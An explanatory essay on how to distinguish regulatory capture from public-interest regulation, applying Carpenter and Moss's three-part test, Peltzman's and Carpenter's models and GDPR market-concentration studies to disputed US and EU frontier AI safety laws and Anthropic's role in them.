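# Regulatory capture and public-interest regulation in AI policy: how to tell them apart

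## What regulatory capture is, and which AI safety laws are accused of it

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry deliberately and repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Historians, economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and broadcasting. Public-interest regulation, by contrast, consists of rules whose content is best explained by a public purpose, such as preventing harm, regardless of who gains or loses. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted safety rules for the companies that train the most capable AI models, and critics often say that such rules serve the large companies they regulate.

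One such dispute began in December 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published a long post about his years of personal work on American AI bills, including alternative designs he had drafted for one Californian bill. The post drew nearly 1.9 million views and much anger, according to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网). A user named Alexey Fateev asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American law, and concluded that Amodei wanted power for Anthropic and control over who may develop AI. Other users suggested a commercial motive, saying strict rules would hold back open-source models, which are free to download and compete with Anthropic's.

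The same post contains the defence. Amodei wrote that the large AI companies detested California's SB 1047 of 2024, and that a veto looked almost certain unless at least one of them stayed neutral. After California passed a later law, SB 53, Anthropic pressed Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts for something stronger. A company might behave this way because it hopes to keep competitors out of its market or because it believes its own warnings.

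Amodei was answering a different complaint, from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute. Bullock had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about frontier safety legislation, and that people now had to judge the company by its actions. Two months earlier, *Politico* had published a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the draft read as if the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, said more bluntly that Anthropic was trying to write its own laws. Within one autumn, people accused Anthropic of promoting rules that were too strict for its rivals and also of promoting rules that were too lax for itself.

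The charge comes from across the political spectrum. The libertarian magazine *Reason* (2025) argued that established firms have legal departments large enough to handle many different state AI laws, while startups with little capital do not. It advised anyone who hopes to rein in Big Tech to consider why Anthropic is calling for regulation. In the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supported regulation but warned against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed an AI safety law in July 2026, he blamed the lack of a federal law on politicians who "are captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Because the charge can be made equally well against supporters and opponents of the same law, the term has to be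 defined before it can help settle a dispute.

### Two accounts of where regulation comes from

On the public-interest account, legislatures regulate to prevent harms that markets alone do not. People cannot protect themselves from tainted food, failing banks or dirty air by shopping around, and any effect on a given firm's profits is incidental. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives California's SB 53 a rationale of this sort. Models have now been documented finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and breaking into external databases, risks that were once hypothetical. Officials may lock in useless rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. A law that makes developers disclose what they know is a way to get the evidence officials need.

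George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, reversed this account in 1971. He argued that regulation is "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its ...". A few firms with a lot at stake can organise far more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. The firms can offer politicians votes, money and allies in return for the state's power to keep competitors out, which no private company has on its own. Stigler's examples were weight limits on trucks and the licensing of occupations. Legislatures rather than agencies had passed most of those rules, so his theory also covers statutes, the form most contested AI rules have taken so far.

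People suspected regulators of serving the industries they regulate before there was a theory of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission created by the Act satisfied the popular demand for supervision, that this supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that the commission would come to share the railways' views as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the first national regulator in the United States was captured. In the introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a volume of studies on the subject, Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out that the letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, and leaves open whether the commission behaved as he predicted.

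Carpenter and Moss make a similar complaint about the later literature. Stigler had recommended inferring a law's purpose from who gained by it, and many economists followed, though the method has drawn heavy criticism. He also treated capture as more or less inevitable, so the natural response was to weaken or remove regulation. Carpenter and Moss accept that capture is real but doubt that anyone has shown it carefully enough.

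### The definition and its three requirements

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as a result or process in which regulation moves "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward what the regulated industry wants. The shift can be in the law itself or in how officials apply it, and it must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

The *public interest* is the hardest part to define. Some would measure it by what democratic majorities and their representatives repeatedly choose, others by the calculations of welfare economics. Carpenter and Moss leave that choice open but require anyone who alleges capture to offer a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning one definite enough for evidence or argument to defeat it. "Good AI policy" is too vague, but "A law on frontier AI serves the public if it makes catastrophic accidents less likely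 at a cost below the harm it prevents" qualifies, because an opponent could show that nobody reads the safety reports or that the dangerous models fall outside the law.

People disagree widely about what AI law is for. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 conference paper by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The experts named 14 distinct goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews. Other goals included innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and community empowerment, and a rule that prevents harm well may do badly on some of these. People can therefore agree on the facts about a law and still disagree about whether it is captured.

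*Intent* means that the industry, or some part of it, actively and knowingly pushes the rule away from the public interest. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is not nearly enough, because the benefit may be an accident or a by-product. Carpenter and Moss concede that such a strict standard will miss some real cases of capture, but they chose it because they think people currently diagnose capture far too often.

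*Regulated industry* is shorthand, because other groups can capture a rule too. A labour union can bend a rule to its own ends, and so can activists who care more about safety or the environment than the general public does. By the same logic, a group that campaigns for AI safety or an investor in AI startups could in principle capture a rule. Members of the AI industry can also want different things, so in AI policy it is rarely enough to say that "the industry" wanted a rule. Wei and colleagues count developers, deployers, cloud companies, hardware suppliers and trade associations among its members, and one of their interviewees warned against treating them as monolithic.

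From the definition Carpenter and Moss derive three things that an argument for capture ought to supply:

1. a defeasible model of the public interest;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. action and intent by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The second requirement calls for a baseline against which to measure the shift. This can be an earlier draft of the same bill or a reasoned estimate of what legislators would have passed if the companies had not intervened. The third requires showing that the industry caused an appreciable part of the change, though not necessarily all of it. This takes evidence of what the industry did, and a motive alone is not enough. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a son who quarrels bitterly with his father a few days before the father is murdered.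 The quarrel makes the son a reasonable suspect, but it is not sufficient evidence to convict him.

Fateev's charge against Amodei is rather weak by this standard. Amodei took plenty of action, by his own account, and a commercial motive is easy to imagine. But Fateev doesn't offer a model of the public interest, show that any actual law moved away from it, or give a reason to think Amodei was seeking that shift. SB 1047 never became law, so the work on its text produced no captured statute, whatever the intention. The case against the leaked federal draft is better on one point, because its critics do say what the public needs: a government able to stop a dangerous model. But the draft is not yet policy, and it won't shift policy if Congress ignores it.

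### Strong and weak capture

Even if someone met all three requirements, it would not follow that the law should be repealed. Carpenter and Moss distinguish two degrees of capture. Capture is strong when it harms the public so much that people would be better off with no regulation of the activity, or with a complete replacement of the rule and the agency behind it. Their example is a rule that shuts newcomers out of an industry entirely and leaves consumers worse off on balance. Capture is weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of a rule but does not eliminate it.

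Let *B* be the net benefit a rule would bring without industry influence, and *L* the amount by which that influence reduces it. Capture is weak if *B* − *L* is still above zero, and strong if *L* exceeds *B*. Suppose a reporting law would be worth 80 million dollars a year to the public after costs, but lobbying wins an exemption that destroys 50 million of this. The law is weakly captured and still worth 30 million, so the sensible response is to close the exemption rather than repeal the law. If the law instead came to protect two or three companies from all competition, at a cost to everyone else of 200 million, repeal would be an improvement. A weakly captured rule can still be bad enough to deserve complete replacement.

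This scale measures how the public fares, not how devoted officials are to the industry. Carpenter and Moss note in passing that capture could count as weak even if a regulator acted wholly in the industry's service, as long as the public got some benefit from the rule. By the same reasoning, a modest favour to industry could ruin a law if it came in the wrong place.

Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common and that strong capture is rarer than Stigler supposed. If they are right, much of the argument over AI laws is incomplete. Evidence that large developers softened a safety law, or gained from it, may be a reason to amend the law. Critics who want the law abolished, or overridden by Congress, must also show that the public would be better off without it. Influence can also weaken rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Repeal would be an odd remedy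 for that, and they suggest that the answer may be to replace the old framework with a firmer one.

### A definition without intent

Wei and colleagues define capture in AI policy as a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. Under this definition, influence that leads to good policy is not capture, and neither is bad policy that companies did not influence. The definition does not require companies to have intended the outcome. It also drops the words "consistently or repeatedly", so a single bad outcome can count.

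Suppose a developer sincerely believes that only tests designed by developers can detect dangerous abilities in a model. Its engineers persuade a state agency to base its rule on that belief, and the tests turn out to miss such abilities. Wei and colleagues could call this capture, since industry influence produced an outcome against the public interest. Carpenter and Moss could not, because nobody knowingly pushed for a harmful rule. The two definitions differ most over what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, where officials absorb an industry's assumptions through shared background, respect for its status or familiarity. Wei and colleagues list it among their mechanisms of capture. Carpenter and Moss count it only if the firms set out to shape the intellectual climate for their private benefit, which would be very hard to document.

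The looser definition seems more practical for someone repairing a law, because a bad rule that came from company advice needs fixing whether or not the advice was sincere. But most public accusations of capture in AI also say that a company is using talk of safety as a cover for profit. That is a claim about intent, so whoever makes it has to meet the stricter definition.

Wei and colleagues also observed that most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" for only one pattern, Stigler's, in which incumbents back stringent rules such as licensing to block newcomers. Most of their interviewees worried more about the opposite, rules that are too weak or absent. In early 2024, most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. None of the American laws in dispute existed then, so the finding is little evidence about those laws.

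### The case that comes closest

Carpenter and Moss offer the Civil Aeronautics Board as a case that meets this demanding standard. The Board was a federal agency, now defunct, that controlled which airlines could enter the American market. People made all three of the necessary claims about it. Critics widely held that its control of entry did not serve the public. At Senate hearings in February 1975, Donald Baker, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, blamed the Board's wide discretion and how it was used. He told the senators that, historically, regulated companies had generally had heavy influence over their agencies, which then used their discretion in the companies' favour.

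The later record supports the first claim well. The government dismantled the Board's restrictions, and *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the Carpenter and Moss volume, describes a consensus that opening up commercial air travel benefited the public. But Carpenter and Moss do not reach a verdict, because they consider the third requirement unproved. It requires that the airlines' intent and action were powerful enough to have plausibly caused at least part of the shift. Baker's testimony does not prove this either, because it describes how agencies behave in general and comes from an official who was arguing for a change in the law.

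Wallach finds it telling that this admission appears in a footnote, and concludes that probably no case can meet the definition without controversy. Wallach's larger criticism is that, in politics, calling an agency captured accuses it of bad faith in the language of social science. The accuser no longer has to explain why a particular policy fails the public, because anyone who defends the policy can be dismissed as a tool of special interests.

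This fairly describes much of what people say about AI laws, but it seems a better argument for the three requirements than against them, because someone who must first state a model of the public interest has to consider whether the policy is any good. The airline case does lower expectations for what can be shown about AI laws. The causal claim was still open after decades of operation, congressional hearings and the abolition of the agency, and the oldest American AI safety law has been in force for less than a year. Carpenter and Moss write that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to judge on inconclusive data, and that anyone whose argument lacks one of the three components should be correspondingly modest about what they have established.

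### The laws and bills in dispute

Most of the argument is about seven measures. They concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The measures generally identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them.

SB 1047 came first in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 as too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), a summary by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies. Partly because of the controversy, later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The main result is SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, *Navigating a National Patchwork*, 2026). In what Ziosi calls a "trust but verify"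 arrangement, the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims.

New York and Illinois built on the Californian model. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes the three state laws as what looks like a deliberately coordinated set with shared definitions. According to Dunne, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adds an oversight office, and Illinois adds an independent third-party audit that no other American jurisdiction requires. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, reports that the audits are annual. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, confirms that all three states have enacted their laws, which share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident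 reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them.

No comparable federal statute exists. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed the FRONTIER Act. In June 2026 they had circulated a discussion draft under another title, the Great American AI Act. According to Dunne, that draft would have had federally licensed organisations audit the development of large models, and it would have preempted (overridden) other state law on the subject.

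The status of Anthropic's leaked draft is less certain. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the head of the company's federal affairs team, who called the draft a translation of Anthropic's policy framework into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the text after safety advocates protested. *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in December Amodei described the draft as short of a formal bill and said it was written because some of those offices had asked for it.

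| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Dead; Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | Safety protocols and a shutdown capability, with liability for severe harm |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | State law | Report safety incidents, under a new oversight office |
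| Illinois SB 315 | State law; Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 | Undergo a yearly independent audit of safety practices |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules and Code of Practice | Duties in application since August 2025; the Code is voluntary | Document models; for the most capable, assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress, not law | Independent audits by licensed bodies, going by the sponsors' June draft |
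| Anthropic's leaked draft | Unofficial text under revision | Safety duties for developers, with a narrow federal power to block a model |

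## Why a law can favour incumbents without being captured

Much of the suspicion about the seven measures begins with who gains from them. If a safety law burdens a startup more than OpenAI or Google, people may suspect that OpenAI or Google wanted it that way. This reasoning goes back to George Stigler, who in a 1975 note quoted by Carpenter and Moss told economists to work out as precisely as they could who gains and who loses from a regulation, and by how much. Stigler wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects", since a law's announced goals may have little to do with what it does.

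The rule is attractive because politicians seldom admit to doing favours, while anyone with the data can measure profits and market shares. Stigler had already used it well in 1971, in discussing American quotas for imported oil. The official reason for the quotas was that the country needed its own oil supply in case of war. Stigler pointed out that a tariff would have been a cheaper way to secure one, because the treasury would have kept the profits that the quotas left with the industry. This is a better argument than the general rule because Stigler identified a cheaper policy that would have served the declared purpose, as well as observing that the oil companies gained. The government's choice of quotas therefore needed explaining.

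### Peltzman's model

Sam Peltzman accepted most of Stigler's theory but not the conclusion that one group wins everything. His *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) describes a politician who sets an industry's price, controls entry to it, and wants the largest possible majority. Political support is *M*(*p*, *π*), where *p* is the price consumers pay and *π* is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises and grows as profit rises. Peltzman assumes that an industry gives less support for another million dollars when it is already rich, and that consumers resent a further price increase more when they already pay a lot.

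The politician cannot choose price and profit separately, because the industry's profit depends on the price. At the competitive price, which just covers costs, the industry makes no excess profit. As the price rises, profit grows more and more slowly until it peaks at the monopoly price. Above that, the industry loses more from reduced sales than it gains from the higher price. Let *a* be the support the politician wins from one more dollar of profit, *b* the support lost by raising the price one dollar, and *s* the extra profit from that price increase. The politician does best where *a* × *s* = *b*, because a small price increase from there would lose as much support as it won.

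Suppose a product costs 20 dollars to make and consumers buy 100 − *p* units at price *p*. The competitive price is 20 dollars, and the monopoly price is 60 dollars, at which the industry earns 1,600 dollars. Cutting the price from 60 to 59 dollars reduces the industry's total profit by one dollar and makes consumers about 40 dollars better off. A politician who needs any support from consumers will make that cut, so the price ends up below the monopoly level. In the formula, *s* is zero at the monopoly price, so nothing balances *b*.

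Near the competitive price, by contrast, an increase from 20 to 21 brings the industry 79 dollars and costs consumers 79.50. The politician gains if giving 79 dollars to a few firms wins more support than taking 79.50 from many buyers loses. Stigler's argument about organisation makes that likely, since the firms will notice and most of the buyers won't. The price therefore rises above the competitive level until a further increase would lose as much support as it wins. This half of the result is less secure than the other, because if extra profit won the politician no support, the price would stay at the competitive level.

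In this model, an industry's gain is poor evidence that the politician was serving the industry, because the politician was also seeking consumers' support. Peltzman warns against treating profits above a fair return as the mark of a captured regulator. When costs fall or demand grows, the politician has more to distribute and tends to let profits rise while cutting prices, so the most profitable regulated firms should have the lowest prices. But a company's failure to get everything it asked for does not show that a law is free of capture, because even a politician who strongly favours an industry will give it less than it wants.

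Peltzman concedes that the model alone does not show how far the price lies from either extreme. Testing it requires observing what happens when conditions change. He expects regulation to shift toward producers in depressions and toward consumers in booms. AI safety laws don't set prices, so *p* would have to stand for whatever the public gives up, such as having to pay more for AI models or remaining exposed to a danger the law doesn't address. Nobody has quantified that for any of the seven measures.

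### Every law has winners

Roger Noll, another economist, raised a more basic objection in 1989. Every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners, and for organisations that represent them, is practically certain to find some. Noll called this "the lurking danger of tautology", in a passage that Carpenter and Moss endorse. If a law counts as captured whenever some organised group gained from it, every law is captured, and the term can't distinguish one law from another.

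The yearly audits that Illinois requires benefit audit firms and perhaps any developer large enough to have its paperwork in order. If the legislature had left the audits out, developers would have saved the fees, and a critic could have named them as the winners. If it had passed no law, the winners would have been the companies and investors who wanted none. Stigler's rule identifies a suspect in each case, whether or not that suspect influenced the outcome.

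Stigler did say it would count against the theory if a group with a lot to gain and low costs of political action lost to a group with less to gain and higher costs. This seems to happen fairly often. In *Corralling Capture*, the law professor Engstrom notes that large, scattered groups have repeatedly won on environmental, consumer and tax policy, while concentrated interests have sometimes lost spectacularly. Engstrom finds little solid evidence for the classic, materialist version of capture.

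Defenders of a law can exploit the same looseness because, as Engstrom also observes, people can present virtually any policy as serving the public. Anyone alleging capture therefore needs a baseline, such as the tariff Stigler used for oil. Critics of AI laws who point only to the winners have not yet offered a baseline.

### How a neutral regulator comes to favour established firms

Noll's objection shows that somebody always gains, but it does not explain why the gainers are so often large, old firms. A believer in capture could reply that this pattern is the real evidence. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later edited the capture volume with Moss, examined the pattern with a mathematical model in *Protection without Capture* (2004). The model assumes that all firms have the same political influence and make products of the same quality, and larger and older firms still get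 better treatment.

The regulator in the model must approve each product before a firm can sell it, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. It cares about its reputation for protecting the public. Approving a dangerous drug damages that reputation, and a later recall does not repair it. But the regulator cannot refuse every drug, because patients who need treatment put pressure on it and on the politicians who oversee it.

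Clinical trials produce evidence about a drug's danger gradually, and chance affects the results. The regulator starts with an estimate of the danger and updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new data. At any moment it can approve the drug or wait. Waiting is valuable because the next results may expose a danger, and it is most valuable when the regulator knows least. So the regulator approves the drug only once the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm by a safety margin, which shrinks as the uncertainty does.

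Carpenter then lets firms differ in how carefully they make their products. A drug's danger is now the sum of a part specific to the drug and a part specific to the firm, and the regulator learns something about the firm from each application. Suppose each part has a variance of 1 before any evidence comes in, and the trial results have a noise variance of 1 over a year. The regulator starts with a total variance of 2 for an unknown firm's drug and 1 for a drug from a firm it already knows perfectly. After *t* years of trials, the remaining variance is 1 ÷ (½ + *t*) for the newcomer's drug and 1 ÷ (1 + *t*) for the familiar firm's. The variance falls to one half after one year for the familiar firm and after eighteen months for the newcomer. The newcomer therefore needs six more months of trials to make the regulator equally sure, even if its drug is just as safe.

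In a model of drug approval, a regulator may approve a drug from a firm with a below-average safety record sooner than one from an unknown firm, even when the trial results are identical. The regulator acts sooner because it has less left to learn about the firm it knows, not because it has any special dislike of uncertainty. The known firm has this advantage only when its record is not too bad and the approval comes fairly early in the review.

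Being first also helps a firm. Carpenter assumes that patients who have a treatment stop pressing the regulator for another. Suppose a disease has 100 sufferers and the first drug cures 40 of them. A second drug that works for half of all patients is better, but it can cure only 30 of the 60 who remain. Leaving aside drugs still in development, the regulator gains less by approving the second drug and will take longer to do so. Large firms have the capital to enter new markets early, so they get this advantage more often. They also survive delay more easily, since a startup with only one product can run out of money during a long review.

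None of this requires a firm to lobby anyone, but Carpenter does not conclude that capture is absent from drug regulation. When he adds a term for a firm's political clout, the advantage of entering early grows, so political influence and the innocent mechanism can reinforce each other. In *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues again traced favourable treatment of first entrants to two possible causes, regulatory capture and the co-optation of consumers. An economist who knows only that older firms get faster approvals cannot tell which cause is responsible.

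More detailed data could help distinguish Carpenter's explanation from capture. If Carpenter is right, the advantage of large firms should shrink or vanish once researchers compare firms that have submitted the same number of applications. A firm's reputation for safety should also affect its treatment, which capture theory gives no reason to expect. The head start for early drugs should depend on how well patients have organised, whereas under capture it should depend on how well producers have. Carpenter cites a 1997 study by Olson, which found that firms with more past applications got quicker decisions on drugs approved between 1990 and 1992. This finding gives Carpenter some support but does not settle the matter, because firms with many applications also tend to be large.

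The model has limits that matter for AI. It treats the flow of applications as given and assumes an agency that never forgets, although real officials take their knowledge with them when they leave. It also concerns approvals, whereas California's SB 53 requires developers to publish and report information but doesn't make them wait for permission. The familiarity effect would be more likely under the Illinois audits or a federal power to block an AI model. An auditor on a fifth visit to a large developer already knows the company's methods and may need less time and proof than on a first visit to a newcomer.

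### Predation through regulation

In "Predation through Regulation" (1987), the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas examined the rules of two American agencies, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They found that the rules' relative effects on wages and profits fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in the southern states. They argued that these effects were not innocent, and concluded that some firms were using the rules to enrich themselves and impoverish their rivals.

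Bartel and Thomas gave two arguments that the harm to rivals was intended, both of which Carpenter and Moss quote. The first was that OSHA and the EPA had needlessly worsened the uneven effects of their rules, or even created them, above all by enforcing the rules more strictly against some firms than others. The second was that Congress had shown no interest in reforming the agencies despite growing evidence that they were inefficient. Bartel and Thomas inferred that politicians might well have cared chiefly about the harm to rivals.

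Carpenter and Moss object that this infers far too much from statistical correlations. The figures show which firms bore the costs, but the politicians' motives are an inference. The objection seems right about Congress. They make a similar point about W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who studied OSHA's limits on cotton dust. Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and presumed that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. But laws also survive because two chambers and a president must agree to change them, or because the public likes them.

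Enforcement deserves more weight than Carpenter and Moss give it. If inspectors went easier on large firms than on small ones that posed the same danger, the law's safety purpose would not explain the difference. The agency's leniency would need another explanation, as the oil quotas did. It would still not prove capture, since an inspector who knows a large firm well may need fewer visits to be satisfied. To show capture, Bartel and Thomas would have had to compare firms with similar records and then show that the favoured firms had sought the leniency.

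### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators could enforce from 25 May 2018, restricts how companies collect and share personal data. Large American technology companies had lobbied to weaken the draft, so it would be odd to call the law their project. Yet researchers found that Google and Facebook increased their share of one market within a week of the law becoming enforceable.

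Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media tools. Their sample combined the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, for a total of more than 27,000 different sites. They scanned each homepage 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which outside suppliers the page contacted. The first scan took place in the two days before the deadline.

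A week after the deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers by about 15 per cent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites tended to keep the big ones. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of all the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. The index rose by 17 per cent across all suppliers and by 25 per cent in advertising. When sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of the two, they kept Google's in 98.9 per cent of cases. Without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen by 6.2 per cent.

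| Suppliers | Index before the deadline | One week after | Change after one week | Change by end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Visitor statistics | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Most of the increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of the year, though advertising, which regulators were watching most closely, was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated than before the deadline. The later figures are also less reliable. Johnson and colleagues had no control group, because sites outside Europe also changed how they treated European visitors, and the use of outside suppliers had been growing for years before the law. The sudden drop in that use is much easier to attribute to the GDPR, since about three quarters of it happened within about two days of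 the deadline. Peukert and colleagues, who collected data as an American visitor would see it, also found that concentration rose and that Google played the dominant part.

The websites themselves decided which suppliers to drop. A site that broke the law risked a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue, and it might reasonably have thought that a large supplier offered a better service or was more likely to comply. That is enough to explain Google's gain, even if no regulator favoured it. Later events also fit badly with the idea that Google controlled the enforcement. The French data regulator fined Google 100 million euros in December 2020 and another 150 million in January 2022 over its use of cookies, and fined Facebook 60 million, though these are small sums for such companies. The study did not look at lobbying over particular clauses, so somebody may still have shaped a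 provision to suit themselves, but the rise in concentration is not evidence that anyone did.

The effects on smartphone apps were larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the market, they estimated that in the long run the GDPR reduced both app use and consumer surplus (what apps are worth to people beyond what they pay) by about a third.

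Apps that survived faced fewer new competitors, so the GDPR too may look like a law made for incumbents. But the figures cover exit, entry and use, and don't show that anyone sought this result. Janßen and colleagues also don't count the value of privacy, so a reader who values it highly could accept all their figures and still support the law. Even if the GDPR did more harm than good, that would not show capture. Carpenter argues in an article for ProMarket, an online publication on regulation and competition, that costs exceeding benefits may cast doubt on a policy's wisdom, but that inefficient regulation is not by itself captured regulation.

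### What must be added to the gain

An incumbent's gain from an AI law is weak evidence that the law was captured. Suppose that one law in four is captured, and that incumbents gain from 90 per cent of captured laws and 70 per cent of the others. Learning that incumbents gained from a law then raises the probability of capture from 25 per cent to 30 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the result will be much the same whenever incumbents gain from most laws, captured or not, and compliance costs alone may make that true of AI laws. A fact found in 40 per cent of captured laws and only 5 per cent of the others would be stronger evidence, raising the probability from 25 per cent to 73 per cent.

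Carpenter's *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) gives several innocent reasons why a policy may match an industry's wishes. Officials may be representing people who happen to agree with the industry, they may have sensible grounds for treating some firms differently, or the public and the industry may want the same thing. Anyone alleging capture therefore needs evidence that these reasons do not explain.

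A burden that the law's purpose does not require may be evidence of capture. Suppose a bill obliged every developer to keep a permanent safety staff of fifty, when an outside auditor could find the same faults in the same models for a tenth of the cost. The requirement would hurt small developers and add nothing to safety, and its supporters would have to explain why they had not chosen the cheaper method. Once officials have begun to apply a law, better evidence may be that they treat two firms with similar models and safety records differently. If the officials had dealt with both firms equally often, familiarity could not explain the difference.

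Deciding what the purpose requires is harder for a statute than for an agency. In the ProMarket article, Carpenter suggests taking the public interest from the laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld, and then asking whether industry has pushed an agency away from them. That would work for New York's new oversight office, whose decisions people can compare with the RAISE Act. But a critic who claims that companies distorted the Act itself needs a model of the public interest from outside it.

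Even a needless burden may be a mistake that legislators made without industry influence. Carpenter and Moss's definition also requires that the industry acted on purpose and plausibly caused some of the change. For an AI bill, the strongest evidence would be a clause that was missing from one draft and appeared in the next after a large developer had asked for it, and that burdens the developer's rivals without making any model safer.

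## Who bears the costs and who is kept out of the market

A clause can protect a large developer from its rivals only if it imposes costs on them. Who bears a law's costs also affects who fights over it, and the political scientist James Q. Wilson built a theory of regulation on this idea in 1980, when he edited *The Politics of Regulation*, a volume on nine American regulatory programmes. According to *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), Wilson found the idea that regulated industries determine the outcome much too simple. He distinguished four types of politics, according to whether a rule's costs and its benefits each fall on a few identifiable groups or on nearly everyone.

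| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to nearly everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **A few bear the costs** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Nearly everyone bears the costs** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

Stigler's theory describes client politics, in which a small group gains a lot and everyone else loses a little. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter by Charles Cameron of Princeton, gives tax loopholes as an example. The beneficiaries lobby to keep their loophole, and most other taxpayers don't know it exists.

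Entrepreneurial politics is the reverse. A rule would impose large costs on a few firms and help each member of the public a little, so the firms resist, and the rule usually passes only if someone takes up the public's cause. California's 2018 privacy law came about in roughly this way. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, recounts that a wealthy property developer funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and that legislators hurriedly passed their own law to forestall it. They relied partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders, which softened the requirements.

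AI safety laws seem at first to belong in the same category. A handful of developers pay for the reports and audits, while anyone could be hurt in an AI disaster. Cameron remarks that future victims of gun violence are poorly organised because they don't yet know who they are, and the same is true of future victims of AI. If the laws do belong in this category, we would expect large developers to mostly oppose them.

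Critics think AI safety laws are really client politics, in which established developers benefit while the public faces higher prices and fewer startups. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the political process under-represents entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market. These entrepreneurs are as hard to organise as the future victims of a disaster.

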